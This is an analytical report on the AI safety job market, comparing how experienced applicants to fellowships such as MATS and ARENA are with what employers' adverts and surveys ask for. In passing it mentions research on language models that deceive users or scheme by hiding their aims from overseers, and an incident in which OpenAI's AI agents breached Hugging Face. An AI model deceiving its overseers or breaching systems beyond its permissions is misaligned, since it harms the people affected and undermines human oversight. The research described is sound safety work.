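# Junior applicants and experienced hires in AI safety recruitment

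## Who hires for AI safety work and how people enter it

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Technical work involves research and engineering on the systems themselves, while policy work deals with laws, standards and government. Applicants and employers both complain about the technical job market. Students and recent graduates apply in large numbers and most are rejected, while employers say they cannot find enough people who can already work without close supervision.

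### The work and who pays for it

Much of the work starts from the worry that an AI system could turn out misaligned. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* uses "misaligned" to describe a system that pursues goals nobody gave it and hurts people as a result. A typical research task is to detect when a language model is deceiving its user. A researcher might train a model to conceal a fact, then check whether measurements of the model's internal activity reveal it. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, offered between $300,000 and $1 million for work on detecting and reducing deception, according to *Funding*, a list of AI safety grants from March 2026.

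An engineer at an AI company, by contrast, may have to make a model that the public already uses produce fewer harmful outputs, without making it worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. Many jobs mix the two kinds of work, and nearly all involve programming.

The biggest employers include frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable models), such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They pay their safety staff the same way they pay other employees. Governments run institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, and universities pay professors, postdocs and PhD students. Some people work alone on grants from funders such as the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individuals and small projects.

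Nonprofits also hire for AI safety work, and they depend mostly on donations. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gives the example of Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly named Open Philanthropy. Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its own AI agents breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. His projection assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would both list on the stock market. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, noted in November that Anthropic had since listed. Chen counts employees of the frontier companies and the OpenAI Foundation among the field's funders, and suspects that other large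 donors also hold much of their wealth in AI. If so, a crash in AI valuations would hurt nonprofit salaries as well as company ones.

### The usual route in

Most newcomers begin with an introductory course, such as the AGI Strategy course from the training organisation BlueDot. Many students also join an AI safety group at their university, and others teach themselves. ARENA, a bootcamp for engineers who want to move into the field, publishes its whole curriculum, so people who don't get a place can work through it at home. The bootcamp requires Python and basic linear algebra, calculus and probability.

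The next step is usually a fellowship, a funded programme of fixed length in which a newcomer does research under a mentor. The largest is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which runs three or more intakes a year with over 100 fellows and 50 mentors in each, according to its February 2026 job advertisement, *Program Talent Manager*. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists the terms of the main programmes as of early November.

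| Programme | Place | Length | Pay or costs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA (bootcamp) | London | 4–5 weeks | Travel, visa, accommodation and meals |
| ERA | Cambridge, UK | 10 weeks | Stipend, meals, transport, visa and research expenses |
| MATS | Berkeley and London | 12 weeks, with an optional 6–12 months more | $1,250 a week, plus $2,000 a week for computing |
| LASR Labs | London | 13 weeks | £15,000, plus food, office space and travel support |
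| Astra | Berkeley | 5 months | $8,400 a month |
| MATS Residency | London, Berkeley or Washington | 6–24 months | $155,000–$285,000 a year |

The Residency, in the last row, differs from the others because it is closer to a job than to a first step. It pays a professional salary to researchers who pursue their own agenda with considerable independence, and it takes at most 30 people a year.

After a fellowship, some people take a job at a company, nonprofit or government institute. Larkin describes MATS as a programme that often leads to roles at the AI companies. Others get a grant to continue alone or start a PhD, and a few found an organisation. Marius Hobbhahn went through MATS and runs Apollo Research, a safety organisation with its own staff. In a testimonial that MATS used in an advertisement for applicants, he said that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the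 programme.

None of these steps is compulsory. An engineer with a long record in industry can apply straight to a frontier company, and some do.

### Junior and experienced

A junior, or early-career, applicant is a student, a recent graduate, an early PhD student or anyone else with up to about two years of relevant full-time work. An experienced hire has worked in machine learning, engineering or research for several years. Some people fall between these definitions. A fifth-year PhD student may have done more independent research than an engineer with three years at a large firm, and people differ on whether doctoral years count as work experience.

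The AI safety field has no agreed boundary between junior and experienced hires. *Jobs*, a board of AI safety vacancies, uses "Junior" for one to four years of experience and "Mid" for five to nine. A later snapshot of the board uses "Senior" for ten years or more and has a separate "Entry-level" label below "Junior". LASR Labs' technical programme for summer 2026 was labelled entry-level, and Constellation's vacancy for a research programme coordinator, an operations role, was labelled junior. Someone with three and a half years of work would be junior on the board, but not under the definition that ends the junior stage at two years. Sources that use different definitions can therefore report different shares of junior posts for the same set of vacancies.

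Other sources do not define seniority by years of experience. In MATS's interviews with employers in late 2025, "senior" described people who could set a research agenda and work on their own. Years of experience only roughly indicate that ability.

Applicants who are new to AI safety are not necessarily junior. The Astra Fellowship states that applicants need no earlier experience in the field, so second-year students compete for places with programmers who have spent a decade in industry and are just as new to AI safety.

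### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

People in the field often sort researchers by skills as well as years of experience. The most common labels come from MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, a 2024 study by yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues.

An iterator runs experiments on an existing research agenda, learns quickly from the results and runs the next ones. The study's central example is Ethan Perez, who is known for contributing to a wide range of empirical projects. A connector links experiments to theory and opens new agendas, as Paul Christiano has done. Connectors usually have the technical skill to run experiments too, but they choose them based on their own theoretical views. An amplifier understands the research well enough to be useful in it but does the most good by managing people and projects. The study's examples are the staff of organisations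 that train and support researchers, including MATS's own. An important kind of amplifier for any discussion of supervision is the research manager, who supports and guides researchers' projects without necessarily leading the research.

Yams and colleagues acknowledge that skills converge with experience, so a veteran may not fit any of the three labels neatly.

The study is based on 31 interviews from the winter and spring of 2024, each 30 minutes to two hours long. The anonymous interviewees were senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts. The interviewers combined the answers into what they took to be the shared view, and ranked the needs of four kinds of employer or working arrangement.

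| Where the work happens | What it needed most in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier companies | Iterators, then amplifiers |
| Small technical organisations (under 10 full-time staff) | Iterators, then machine-learning engineers |
| Growing technical organisations (10–30 full-time staff) | Amplifiers, then iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators, then connectors |

There were practical reasons for the ranking. The frontier companies had a backlog of experiments and wanted people to clear it. Small organisations had usually formed around one connector's idea and had little use for a second connector. Their founders could manage a handful of people without help, but as an organisation approached 20 staff they no longer could, and they began to look for amplifiers. Funders of independent researchers saw plenty of talented applicants, but wanted them to work on the few directions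 that already looked promising.

This account is now out of date, and it was not based on measurement. Merging 31 conversations into one view hides any disagreements among the interviewees, and the table ranks preferences without showing how strong each one was. MATS also has a stake in the subject because it supplies the people these employers hire. That gives it a good reason to get the answer right, but may also incline it to see the market in terms of what a fellowship can provide. The interviewees' forecasts were also inconsistent. By January 2026, Ryan Kidd of MATS was describing a shift in demand away from iterators, in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*.

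The table puts iterators at the top but leaves out how much experience employers wanted, a detail that has lasted better. It makes the ranking less encouraging for a student who can code and run experiments. Interviewees at the frontier companies were keenest on *experienced* iterators with a strong machine-learning background, who could plan and carry out a whole series of experiments without writing up each step for approval. Nearly every role there also required a very high standard of software development, because a codebase of that size can overwhelm a weaker programmer. Small organisations wanted iterators with some experience, but not necessarily a lot.

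Yams and colleagues thought that even inexperienced iterators could contribute strongly to a team with many experiments to run, and that someone with proven technical ability could become useful fairly quickly if given a problem and a community. However, nearly all the iterators they knew of had first proven themselves in another field, often as productive engineers in industry or academia, and hiring one from outside AI safety could still mean six months or more of extra training. MATS also selected for proven ability. Its research phase lasted ten weeks at the time and the skills take years to build, so it looked for applicants who were "90 percent of the way there".

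### A small field with many applicants

The number of people working on AI safety depends heavily on who is counted. The newest figure covers only the frontier companies and comes from a rough estimate by Olson (2026) in a March newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports the estimate as about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. Around 200 of them work at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Mentat fairly objects that the count has no clear definition of safety work.

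According to the most recent tally of the whole field, in September 2025 there were about 620 full-time-equivalent staff at 68 active technical organisations and roughly 490 more in policy, governance and advocacy. Two half-time researchers count as one full-time equivalent. The tally includes companies, nonprofits, government institutes and university groups with a known interest in AI safety, but not academics who do similar work under another name.

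The 2025 tally lists 15 people at OpenAI, while Olson counts about 200, a gap too wide for six months of hiring to plausibly explain. The tally was meant to include only teams working full-time on advancing safety research, and Olson seems to have used a much broader definition. A reasonable estimate is that technical AI safety employs somewhere from several hundred to perhaps a thousand or more people, and any more exact number depends on the definition used.

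Even the upper end of that range is far smaller than the number of people trying to enter the field. With three intakes of 100, MATS alone produces at least 300 fellows a year, about half of the whole technical workforce in the 2025 tally. Most applicants never become fellows. Larkin, drawing on a May 2026 guide on the forum LessWrong, puts acceptance rates at around 3–10% for the selective full-time programmes and closer to 20% for the part-time remote ones. Anthropic runs its own Fellows Program, which accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applications, or a little over 30 people.

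Those figures count applications, and there are fewer applicants because the same person often applies to several programmes. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, from December 2026, Garg describes an applicant's experience of spending several months applying within AI safety and reading one mentor's page after another, "mostly unsuccessfully, so far". Someone like that may appear in the statistics of four or five programmes in a single season. The low acceptance rates therefore make the applicant pool look larger than it is, though it is still large.

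Employers report difficulty filling posts despite the large number of applicants. In 2024 MATS found unmet demand for both iterators and amplifiers, and in the January 2026 interview Kidd was still explaining why the field is hard to break into when many organisations are hiring. Employers can struggle to hire while applicants struggle to find jobs if most applicants are not the people employers are looking for. The 2024 study found such a mismatch among connectors. Many inexperienced connectors were applying to MATS and similar programmes, but hardly any organisation wanted to hire them. One interviewee, asked whether another "big ideas" person would help, replied that the ideas "would have to be really good". Whether the same mismatch exists in the rest of the market depends on how much experience applicants have and how much the vacancies require.

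## Measuring how junior the applicants are

One explanation for the mismatch is that most applicants are, or recently were, students. This sounds plausible, but there is little evidence to test it. Programmes publish more about the people they accept than about the people who apply, and employers of technical staff publish hardly anything about either group.

"Mostly students" and "mostly junior" are also different claims. Counting students leaves out a graduate eighteen months into a first engineering job, who is still junior, and includes someone finishing a PhD, who no longer clearly is.

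### Counting people

Suppose 100 people are looking for AI safety work, 50 of them junior and 50 experienced. Each junior sends ten applications. Each experienced person already has a job and can be choosy, so they send only two. Employers then receive 500 applications from juniors and 100 from experienced people, so juniors are half of the people but send 83% of the applications.

More generally, let p be the share of people who are junior, and let r be the number of applications a junior sends for each one an experienced person sends. The junior share of applications, s, is then:

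s = rp / (rp + 1 − p)

Anyone who knows s and r can work backwards:

p = s / (s + r(1 − s))

If 60% of applications come from juniors, and the average junior sends five times as many as the average experienced candidate, only 23% of the people looking for work are junior. If the average junior sends twice as many, the share is 43%. These ratios are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real one.

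Even the applicants for a single vacancy overrepresent people who apply widely. People rarely apply twice for the same post, but someone who applies everywhere is more likely to be among the applicants for any given vacancy than someone who applies to two places. A hiring manager can therefore describe their own applicants accurately and still be wrong about the wider pool of candidates. The share of applications that come from junior candidates is useful for estimating how much screening a vacancy will need, but the share of people who are junior is the right figure for judging whether the field has enough experienced candidates.

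Totals from MATS's application records can count the same person more than once. The records come from an unsigned analysis of selection at MATS, dated 10 May 2026, which covers the programme's sixth to tenth cohorts. Applicants to the tenth, in summer 2026, could choose several research tracks, so the track totals in MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, one page of the analysis, add up to 3,465, although only 2,203 people applied. Adding up cohorts also counts returning applicants more than once. The five cohorts received 7,022 completed applications, but 569 of the summer 2026 applicants (about 26%) had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. The number of different people is probably lower by at least several hundred.

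How junior the applicants appear also depends on which pool is measured. An introductory course requires a few hours a week, a fellowship requires months of full-time research, and a job requires a change of career, so they attract different people. The people who get in may also differ from the people who apply. The difference can't have been large on BlueDot Impact's 2022 alignment course, which made 342 offers from 450 applications, according to its *2022 AI Alignment course impact*. At a fellowship that rejects more than nine in ten applicants, the make-up of the cohort depends heavily on what the selectors were looking for.

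Programmes that publish anything about backgrounds often give the highest degree, which is a poor guide to experience. "Bachelor's" covers both someone who graduated last June and someone who has written software for twenty years. To find out how junior applicants are, a programme has to ask for their years of relevant full-time work, along with whether they are studying now if it also wants to identify students.

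### Applicants to MATS

The official MATS figures describe fellows, and the only breakdown of applicants appears to be the unsigned analysis. Whoever produced it had access to application data, mentor evaluations and an alumni survey, and its figure of about 120 places matches the 120 fellows announced in MATS's *Summer 2026*. The education levels below come from another page of the analysis, MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, and the totals are added here.

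| Cohort | Completed applications | No college | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,184 | 2% | 44% | 32% | 20% | 98% |
| 7 | 878 | 2% | 38% | 34% | 24% | 98% |
| 8 | 1,454 | 2% | 36% | 33% | 27% | 98% |
| 9 | 1,296 | 2% | 35% | 36% | 28% | 101% |
| 10 | 2,210 | 0% | 35% | 32% | 8% | 75% |

The written summary beside these numbers contradicts them, and the numbers are the better guide. According to the summary, the bachelor's share has grown and the doctoral share has "shrunk modestly", so the pool is becoming less formally qualified. In the table, the bachelor's share falls from 44% to 35%, and the doctoral share rises for four cohorts and then drops by 20 points at once, which is not modest. The page on selection stages has a similar error in its commentary, which says mentors ranked about 30% of final-stage applicants, while the table gives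 189 out of 804, or 24%.

The drop in doctorates is probably not real either. The last row adds up to only 75%, so about 550 applicants have no recorded education level. The true share with doctorates could be anywhere from 8%, if none of those applicants had one, to 33%, if all of them did, and the previous cohort's 28% falls within that range. The most likely cause is a changed form, since MATS told applicants that it had shortened the application for summer 2026 and that most people would finish in one or two hours. A shorter form may also explain some of the 71% jump in applications between the ninth and tenth cohorts, because people who would not have spent a weekend on an application might spend an hour.

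The four earlier cohorts are more useful because nearly everyone in them has a recorded education level. Undergraduates must be in the "No college" or "Bachelor's" columns. Together, those columns hold 46% of the sixth cohort's applicants and 37% of the ninth's, including some people who graduated years ago, so undergraduates were not a majority of applicants in any of the four cohorts. The same calculation isn't possible for the tenth cohort, because a quarter of its applicants have no recorded level.

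None of this settles whether most applicants were students, because master's and doctoral students count too. The commentary says the share of applicants currently enrolled at a university stayed within "a fairly narrow band", but it gives no number, so the share could be a quarter or three quarters. The comparison between cohorts is also shaky, because the sixth cohort's data had no enrolment field, while the tenth cohort answered a new, explicit question about enrolment.

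### The people MATS accepts

Kidd gave official figures for fellows in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution. The median fellow was 27, the youngest was 18, and the oldest was between 55 and 60. About 20% had not finished a bachelor's degree, and about 15% already had a PhD.

It is hard to tell from the degree columns how junior the applicants are. Only 2% of applicants to the ninth cohort were in the "No college" column, while around 20% of fellows had no bachelor's degree. Most likely, the analysis counts current undergraduates under "Bachelor's"; otherwise, people without degrees must do astonishingly well in selection. The doctoral figures also differ, at 28% of applicants and 15% of fellows. They could be consistent if the applicant figure includes people still working towards a PhD. If it counts only finished doctorates, then MATS accepts a group less qualified than its applicants,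 which would be odd for a programme that selects on research skill.

An earlier MATS survey of alumni found a different mix of degrees. Of those who responded, 40% had a bachelor's as their highest degree, 40% a master's and 20% a PhD. None were still undergraduates, perhaps because those who joined MATS as undergraduates had graduated by the time they answered.

A median age of 27 suggests that half of the fellows finished their first degree at least five years ago, since many people graduate at about 22. They may have spent those years on a PhD, in industry or on something unrelated to machine learning, and age alone doesn't show which. Some fellows are well past the junior stage, as MATS's advice page, *How to get into MATS*, lists senior researchers, technical leads and senior policymakers among past participants. It also lists undergraduates with strong research potential, but doesn't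 give the share of participants in each group.

The applicants MATS turns away are not all novices. In a forum comment written when MATS still accepted about 15% of applicants, Kidd described many of the rejected ones as "very proficient researchers or engineers", some of whom had already done AI safety research. This is one person's impression and doesn't specify years of experience, but Kidd was well placed to see the applications.

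### Bootcamps, courses and other fellowships

ARENA, the London bootcamp, publishes the clearest breakdown of participants. The table combines ARENA's reports on its September 2025 cohort and the next one, which began in January 2026.

| | Autumn 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | about 280 | about 370 |
| Participants | 27 | 29 |
| Undergraduate and master's students | 7 | 6 |
| Current or recent doctoral students | 4 | 7 |
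| Software engineers | 6 | 7 |
| AI safety researchers | 1 | 3 |
| Data scientists | 3 | 1 |
| Cybersecurity practitioners | 1 | 1 |
| Others | 5 | 5 |

Most participants in both ARENA cohorts were not students. Even with recent PhD graduates included, students made up 11 of 27 people in the first cohort and at most 13 of 29 in the second. The categories for the second cohort, in early 2026, add up to 30, so one person was probably counted twice.

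It is harder to work out whether they are mostly junior. ARENA describes many of the early 2026 participants as mid-career software engineers, but it reports the number with at least a year of experience in the job. Someone with eighteen months of experience would be included in that number and still count as junior here. The vast majority of that cohort were between their mid-twenties and early thirties, which is consistent with either two or eight years of work.

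The number of undergraduates fell from four to one between the two cohorts. ARENA had said in 2025 that undergraduates were doing exceptionally well in its selection process, and that it expected to see more of them. Timing may explain the drop. The autumn cohort started on 1 September, before many universities begin teaching, while the next one ran through January, when a full-time course in London would clash with term. With groups this small, the difference could also be due to chance.

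ARENA's applicants may well be younger than its participants. The bootcamp screens for strong programmers with a coding test and interviews, and says it is not a true entry-level programme. Neither report breaks down the 280 or 370 applications by career stage.

BlueDot favoured professionals more openly. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, described a slight lean towards professionals when choosing participants for its alignment course. One reason to continue was attendance, which averaged 7.6 sessions for professionals, 5.9 for undergraduates and 4.5 for high-school students. Jones planned to keep giving undergraduates lower priority in the next round and to start favouring PhD students, who had produced high-quality projects most often. Participants chosen this way will look more senior than the people who applied, but the retrospective doesn't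 give the size of each group, so the gap can't be measured. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* gives a total of more than 10,000 people trained since 2022, also without a breakdown.

Only one programme, the 2022 summer course ML Safety Scholars, has published figures showing a large majority of students. *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* reports that about 85% of participants were undergraduates that autumn, and that second-year students were the largest group, at 32%. But 26% of participants had done machine learning in a job, so some of the students already had work experience.

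SPAR, a part-time research programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, also began among students. Groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford organised an early round, which SPAR's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research* described as an intercollegiate programme for students interested in AI safety. By spring 2026, SPAR had opened to undergraduates, graduate students and professionals at various levels, with more than 130 projects that typically took 5 to 20 hours a week. Those hours can fit around a job as well as lectures, so SPAR may no longer draw the same mix of people.

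The Anthropic Fellows Program is just as hard to classify. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025 and requires no PhD, published papers or previous machine-learning experience. It mentions successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity, but does not say how long they had worked in those fields.

### Openings that draw experienced people

The best evidence that applicants are not all junior comes from the Lateral Workshop, a three-day programme for experienced professionals who want to move into AI safety. Jacob's *Lateral Workshop applications* reports that the first cohort, in summer 2026, attracted over 700 applications. That is nearly a third as many as MATS received for a summer of funded research. The organisers liked the range and quality of the applicants' experience enough to expand the workshop, but still rejected most of them.

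Lateral does not report how many of the 700 applicants had long careers, and the three-day workshop was a much smaller commitment than a fellowship or a new job. The workshop was also not limited to technical research. Lateral most often rejected people because they had not absorbed the field's priorities. Many of the applicants were therefore probably outsiders to AI safety, however experienced they were elsewhere. Still, the result shows that hundreds of people will respond when a programme asks specifically for professionals. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a 2026 interview study, offers similar evidence on a smaller scale. It includes 13 career changers with an average of 15 years' experience.

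Operations jobs also attract many applicants. Kidd said MATS hires about 2% of applicants for these roles because "there are just a ton of applicants". Human resources, finance and legal work require little specialist knowledge of AI safety, so experienced people can bring their skills from other industries. But Kidd did not say how experienced the applicants were, and many could have been recent graduates.

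The same gap weakens a complaint that applicants often make. *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, a February 2026 forum post about a well-known careers organisation, reports that each new role on the organisation's job board seems to attract hundreds of people with elite credentials. The post gives no count to support this impression. Elite credentials also don't show how much work experience applicants have, since a 23-year-old can have a degree from a famous university.

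There is even less evidence for technical research jobs. In an older post, *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research guessed that most technology companies working on AI safety probably receive more than 100 applications per position. His guess doesn't cover how experienced the applicants are.

### Where the claim holds

University groups are made up mostly of students, almost by definition, and so are courses designed for students, such as ML Safety Scholars. Students were not a majority of ARENA's recent participants. At MATS, undergraduates were a minority of applicants in the four cohorts with usable data, but the share who were students of any kind is unknown. People outside SPAR, BlueDot and the Anthropic Fellows Program can't tell whether students are a majority there.

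The claim that applicants are mostly junior is more likely to be true of the research fellowships. These are temporary, many require no experience, and they pay less than a senior engineer would expect to earn, so they should appeal more to people early in their careers. But this is inferred from how the programmes work, and no programme has published data on applicants' years of work that would confirm it. The claim should not be extended to operations roles or to workshops for career changers.

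Employers' complaints are about the applicants for research vacancies, but no published figures show how experienced those applicants are. Employers may be right that few experienced practitioners apply. If so, it is unclear why so few apply for these jobs when hundreds will apply for a three-day workshop.

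## Measuring how much experience employers want

Employers' demands are easier to study than applicants' careers because job advertisements are public, and the share seeking senior people can be counted. But organisations fill some posts without advertising them. Surveys can cover those posts, though employers can tell an interviewer they want ten years' experience without having to act on it. Hiring records show whom employers accepted, which depends on who applied as well as on what the employer wanted. If a team searches for a veteran for six months, gives up and hires a recent graduate, the hiring record won't show that it wanted someone more experienced.

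### One day's vacancies

*The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026) examined 69 openings collected on 17 June 2026 from the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations. It classed 6% of them as open to early-career people, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. Only 11 of the adverts gave a minimum number of years of experience, and the median among those was four.

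A program sorted the jobs using the rules in AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Method & limitations* (2026). A job was open to early-career people if its title included a word such as "intern", "fellow", "junior" or "graduate", or if the description asked for two years' experience or less. It was senior if the title included "senior", "staff", "principal", "lead", "head", "director", "chief", "manager" or "founding". The program assigned no level to jobs that met neither rule, such as a plain "Research Engineer". The percentages equal about four early-career jobs and 32 senior ones out of 69, so nearly half had no level.

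Some of those unclassified jobs may be open to juniors. Apollo Research, which had 12 of the 69 openings, has advertised research posts that require no industry experience and welcome self-taught candidates. Such an advert has no word like "junior" in its title and states no minimum experience, so it doesn't count towards the 6% under the rules. The share of openings a junior could reasonably apply for is probably higher than 6%.

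The senior share also has problems because it relies on job titles. "Manager" covers someone who runs an office as well as someone who runs a research team. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, calls its researchers "Members of Technical Staff", and a program that simply searches for "staff" would count all of them as senior. The project acknowledges that its title rules are coarse and publishes them so that people can disagree with specific choices.

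The headline figures for the 69 openings also combine technical jobs with others, and the most senior titles often belong to people who do no research. Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 Job Postings Tell Us About Talent Needs in AI Safety*, looked at 349 leadership vacancies, with titles such as "Director", "Head" and "Chief". Only 8.6% had a research tag and 2.9% a software engineering tag. The tags cover only the main skills for each job, so some of these jobs may still require a technical background. Even so, a vacancy for a chief of staff is weak evidence about how much experience employers want from researchers.

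Two employers supplied more than half of the openings in the sample. According to AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Coverage roster* (2026), Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, had 24, and the Center for AI Safety had 15. Redwood Research and three other organisations were missing from the sample because their careers pages have no feed that a program can read. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are not on the roster.

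The project looked at Anthropic separately and found a nearly identical early-career share, which it took as a sign that the pattern extends across the field. But it counted every job on Anthropic's jobs board, and most of those are not safety work. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has listed 39 safety, policy and security openings at Anthropic on its own board. Adding that many jobs would have enlarged the project's sample by more than half and could have changed either percentage substantially.

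A count taken on a single day also over-represents jobs that are slow to fill. If an organisation advertises ten junior posts for 20 days each and ten senior posts for 80 days each over a year, 80% of its open posts on an average day will be senior, although it is hiring equal numbers of each. Real posts vary this much in how long they stay open. Hannay (2026), who runs a job board that covers 94 companies, tracked 500 posts in AI evaluation, alignment and related work from opening to closing. The median post stayed open for 46 days, but a quarter closed within 19 days and another quarter were still open after 110. If senior people are harder to find, as employers say, the 46% overstates their share of the people being hired.

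AIS Hiring Snapshot argues that its figures, if anything, understate the difficulty for juniors, because organisations often fill senior posts through their networks without advertising. This is plausible, and it would bias the figures in the opposite direction from the slow-to-fill problem. Nobody has measured either effect, so it is unclear which is larger.

The 6% also looks less unusual next to ordinary software jobs. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site Indeed's research arm, classed 4.5% of American software development postings in the first quarter of 2026 as entry-level, compared with 46% across all occupations. It classed 69.3% of the software postings as senior, which usually means five or more years of experience. It classifies jobs by their tasks instead of their titles, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. Openings for beginners are normally scarce in software, and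 graduates would probably face many of the same difficulties at any technology company as in AI safety.

### The 80,000 Hours job board

A longer-running source seems to contradict this about senior jobs. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* analysed about two years of AI vacancies from the organisation's job board. The board posted an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024. Most were for people with one to four years of experience (classed as junior) or five to nine years (classed as mid-career). Fewer were for complete beginners or senior people.

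Much of the conflict comes from the labels. METR has advertised for a "Senior Software Engineer" with at least seven years' experience. AIS Hiring Snapshot classes that job as senior, but 80,000 Hours classes it as mid-career because its senior band starts at ten years. The labels also differ for less experienced roles. An advert that asks for four years, the median in the June snapshot, falls within the 80,000 Hours junior band. Both sources show that someone leaving university will find very few vacancies that ask for no experience.

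80,000 Hours warned that its figures may understate demand for people with many years or decades of experience. Employers often told the organisation that they would love to hire such people, but they might not advertise those jobs. The job board also includes only vacancies that its staff think are worth listing, and the staff know nonprofits best. They had become better at finding jobs over the period, so part of the growth may come from a more thorough search.

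There seems to be no newer breakdown of AI jobs by experience. Zurek's study covers every AI safety and security vacancy the board posted from March 2023 to March 2026, but it sorts them by skill. Conor Barnes, who manages the board, has published a 2025 count by experience for biosecurity. Of 287 posts, 32 were only entry-level, 69 only junior, 73 only mid-career and 40 only senior, while the rest spanned more than one level. A similar table for AI would settle several of the questions here, and the board already has the labels to produce one.

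That table should leave out the board's other subjects. 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) explains that the organisation stopped posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change in July 2026, but kept posting early-career ones. This made the board as a whole more junior without any change in what employers wanted.

### What employers tell interviewers

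The most encouraging evidence for juniors comes from a 2025 survey by Barnes and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, answered by 38 leaders of organisations working on advanced AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, several said that someone who is talented, or has spent one to three years building a relevant skill, may need only a BlueDot course or a fellowship to know enough about AI to be hired. The respondents made an exception for technical research, the work most fellowship applicants hope to do.

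The "several" leaders behind this finding could be five out of 38. They were also discussing how much knowledge of AI a candidate needs on top of existing skills, so the finding is weak evidence of how much work experience is enough in general. The clearest statement about years of experience concerned policy jobs, where one to three years of general policy experience was plenty. The leaders said the hardest people to hire were chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. None of these is a technical researcher, so the survey is a better guide to the rest of the field than to research teams.

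BlueDot Impact interviewed hiring managers in research, policy and communications for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* (2026). The managers said they struggled to find people who could "own and lead work independently" and who cared about the risks. They would accept either years of professional experience or a few impressive projects as proof. Because few people have five years of experience in AI safety itself, they also looked for a strong record on similar work elsewhere.

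BlueDot's sketches of ideal candidates are much more demanding than "a few impressive projects" suggests. The research lead is a recognised expert with publications and a strong professional network. The engineer has shipped high-quality code in a demanding company and can help a junior colleague who is stuck. Few people manage that within two years of graduating. However, three of the four sketches are for people who lead a function, and BlueDot built them as composites, so they may describe the top of the market rather than the typical vacancy. BlueDot also had a reason to play down years in the field, because its article ends by recommending its own course to capable people who it believes mainly lack context.

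Neither study reports how many employers gave each answer, and both mix technical organisations with others. They are useful for learning what employers look for, but not for calculating the share of jobs open to juniors.

### Eight technical adverts

Individual adverts give more detail about technical work. The eight below come from one frontier company, one government institute and two independent research organisations. Most date from 2026, though Apollo's and one of METR's have no clear date. They don't represent the whole market, and half are from METR.

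Two of the adverts are from the UK's AI Security Institute. *Research Engineer/Research Scientist – Model Transparency*, advertised until June, was for a team that studies whether tests of AI systems can still be trusted. *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist – Red Team*, advertised until March, was for a team that searches for misaligned behaviour. The one company advert is Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. METR's four are *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, the *Senior Software Engineer* already mentioned, and a cloud infrastructure post in METR's job feed (2026). The last is Apollo Research's *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)*, where "scheming" means that a model hides its real aims from the people overseeing it.

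| Employer and post | Minimum years | Other experience wanted | Room for juniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Alignment Science | None given | "Significant" engineering experience and some empirical AI research | No formal credentials needed |
| AI Security Institute, Alignment Red Team | 1, programming in Python professionally | A substantial AI safety project on frontier language models | Junior level named |
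| AI Security Institute, Model Transparency | None given | A track record of relevant, high-quality work | "A range of experience levels" |
| Apollo, Science of Scheming | None given | Excellence in one or more areas, such as running experiments | No industry experience needed |
| METR, research | None given | Experience of carrying out research; ease with open-ended questions | None named |
| METR, evaluation execution | None given | Strong software engineering | None named |
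| METR, platform engineering | 7, or equivalent expertise | Extensive experience of building fast software | Only through equivalent expertise |
| METR, cloud infrastructure | 8 | Expertise in Amazon's cloud services | None named |

METR's four adverts are the most revealing because they come from the same employer and differ only in the work. METR wants seven or eight years of experience from engineers who keep its computing systems running, but gives no number for researchers or the people who run its evaluations. Cloud infrastructure is an established field, and many people have worked in it for eight years. Hardly anyone has spent that long evaluating frontier AI models, so a similar minimum for those roles would leave METR with almost nobody to hire.

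This also makes the four-year median in the June snapshot less reliable. If employers mostly state a minimum for jobs in established trades, the 11 adverts that state one are not typical of the other 58. The project uses the median only as a cross-check on its findings about titles.

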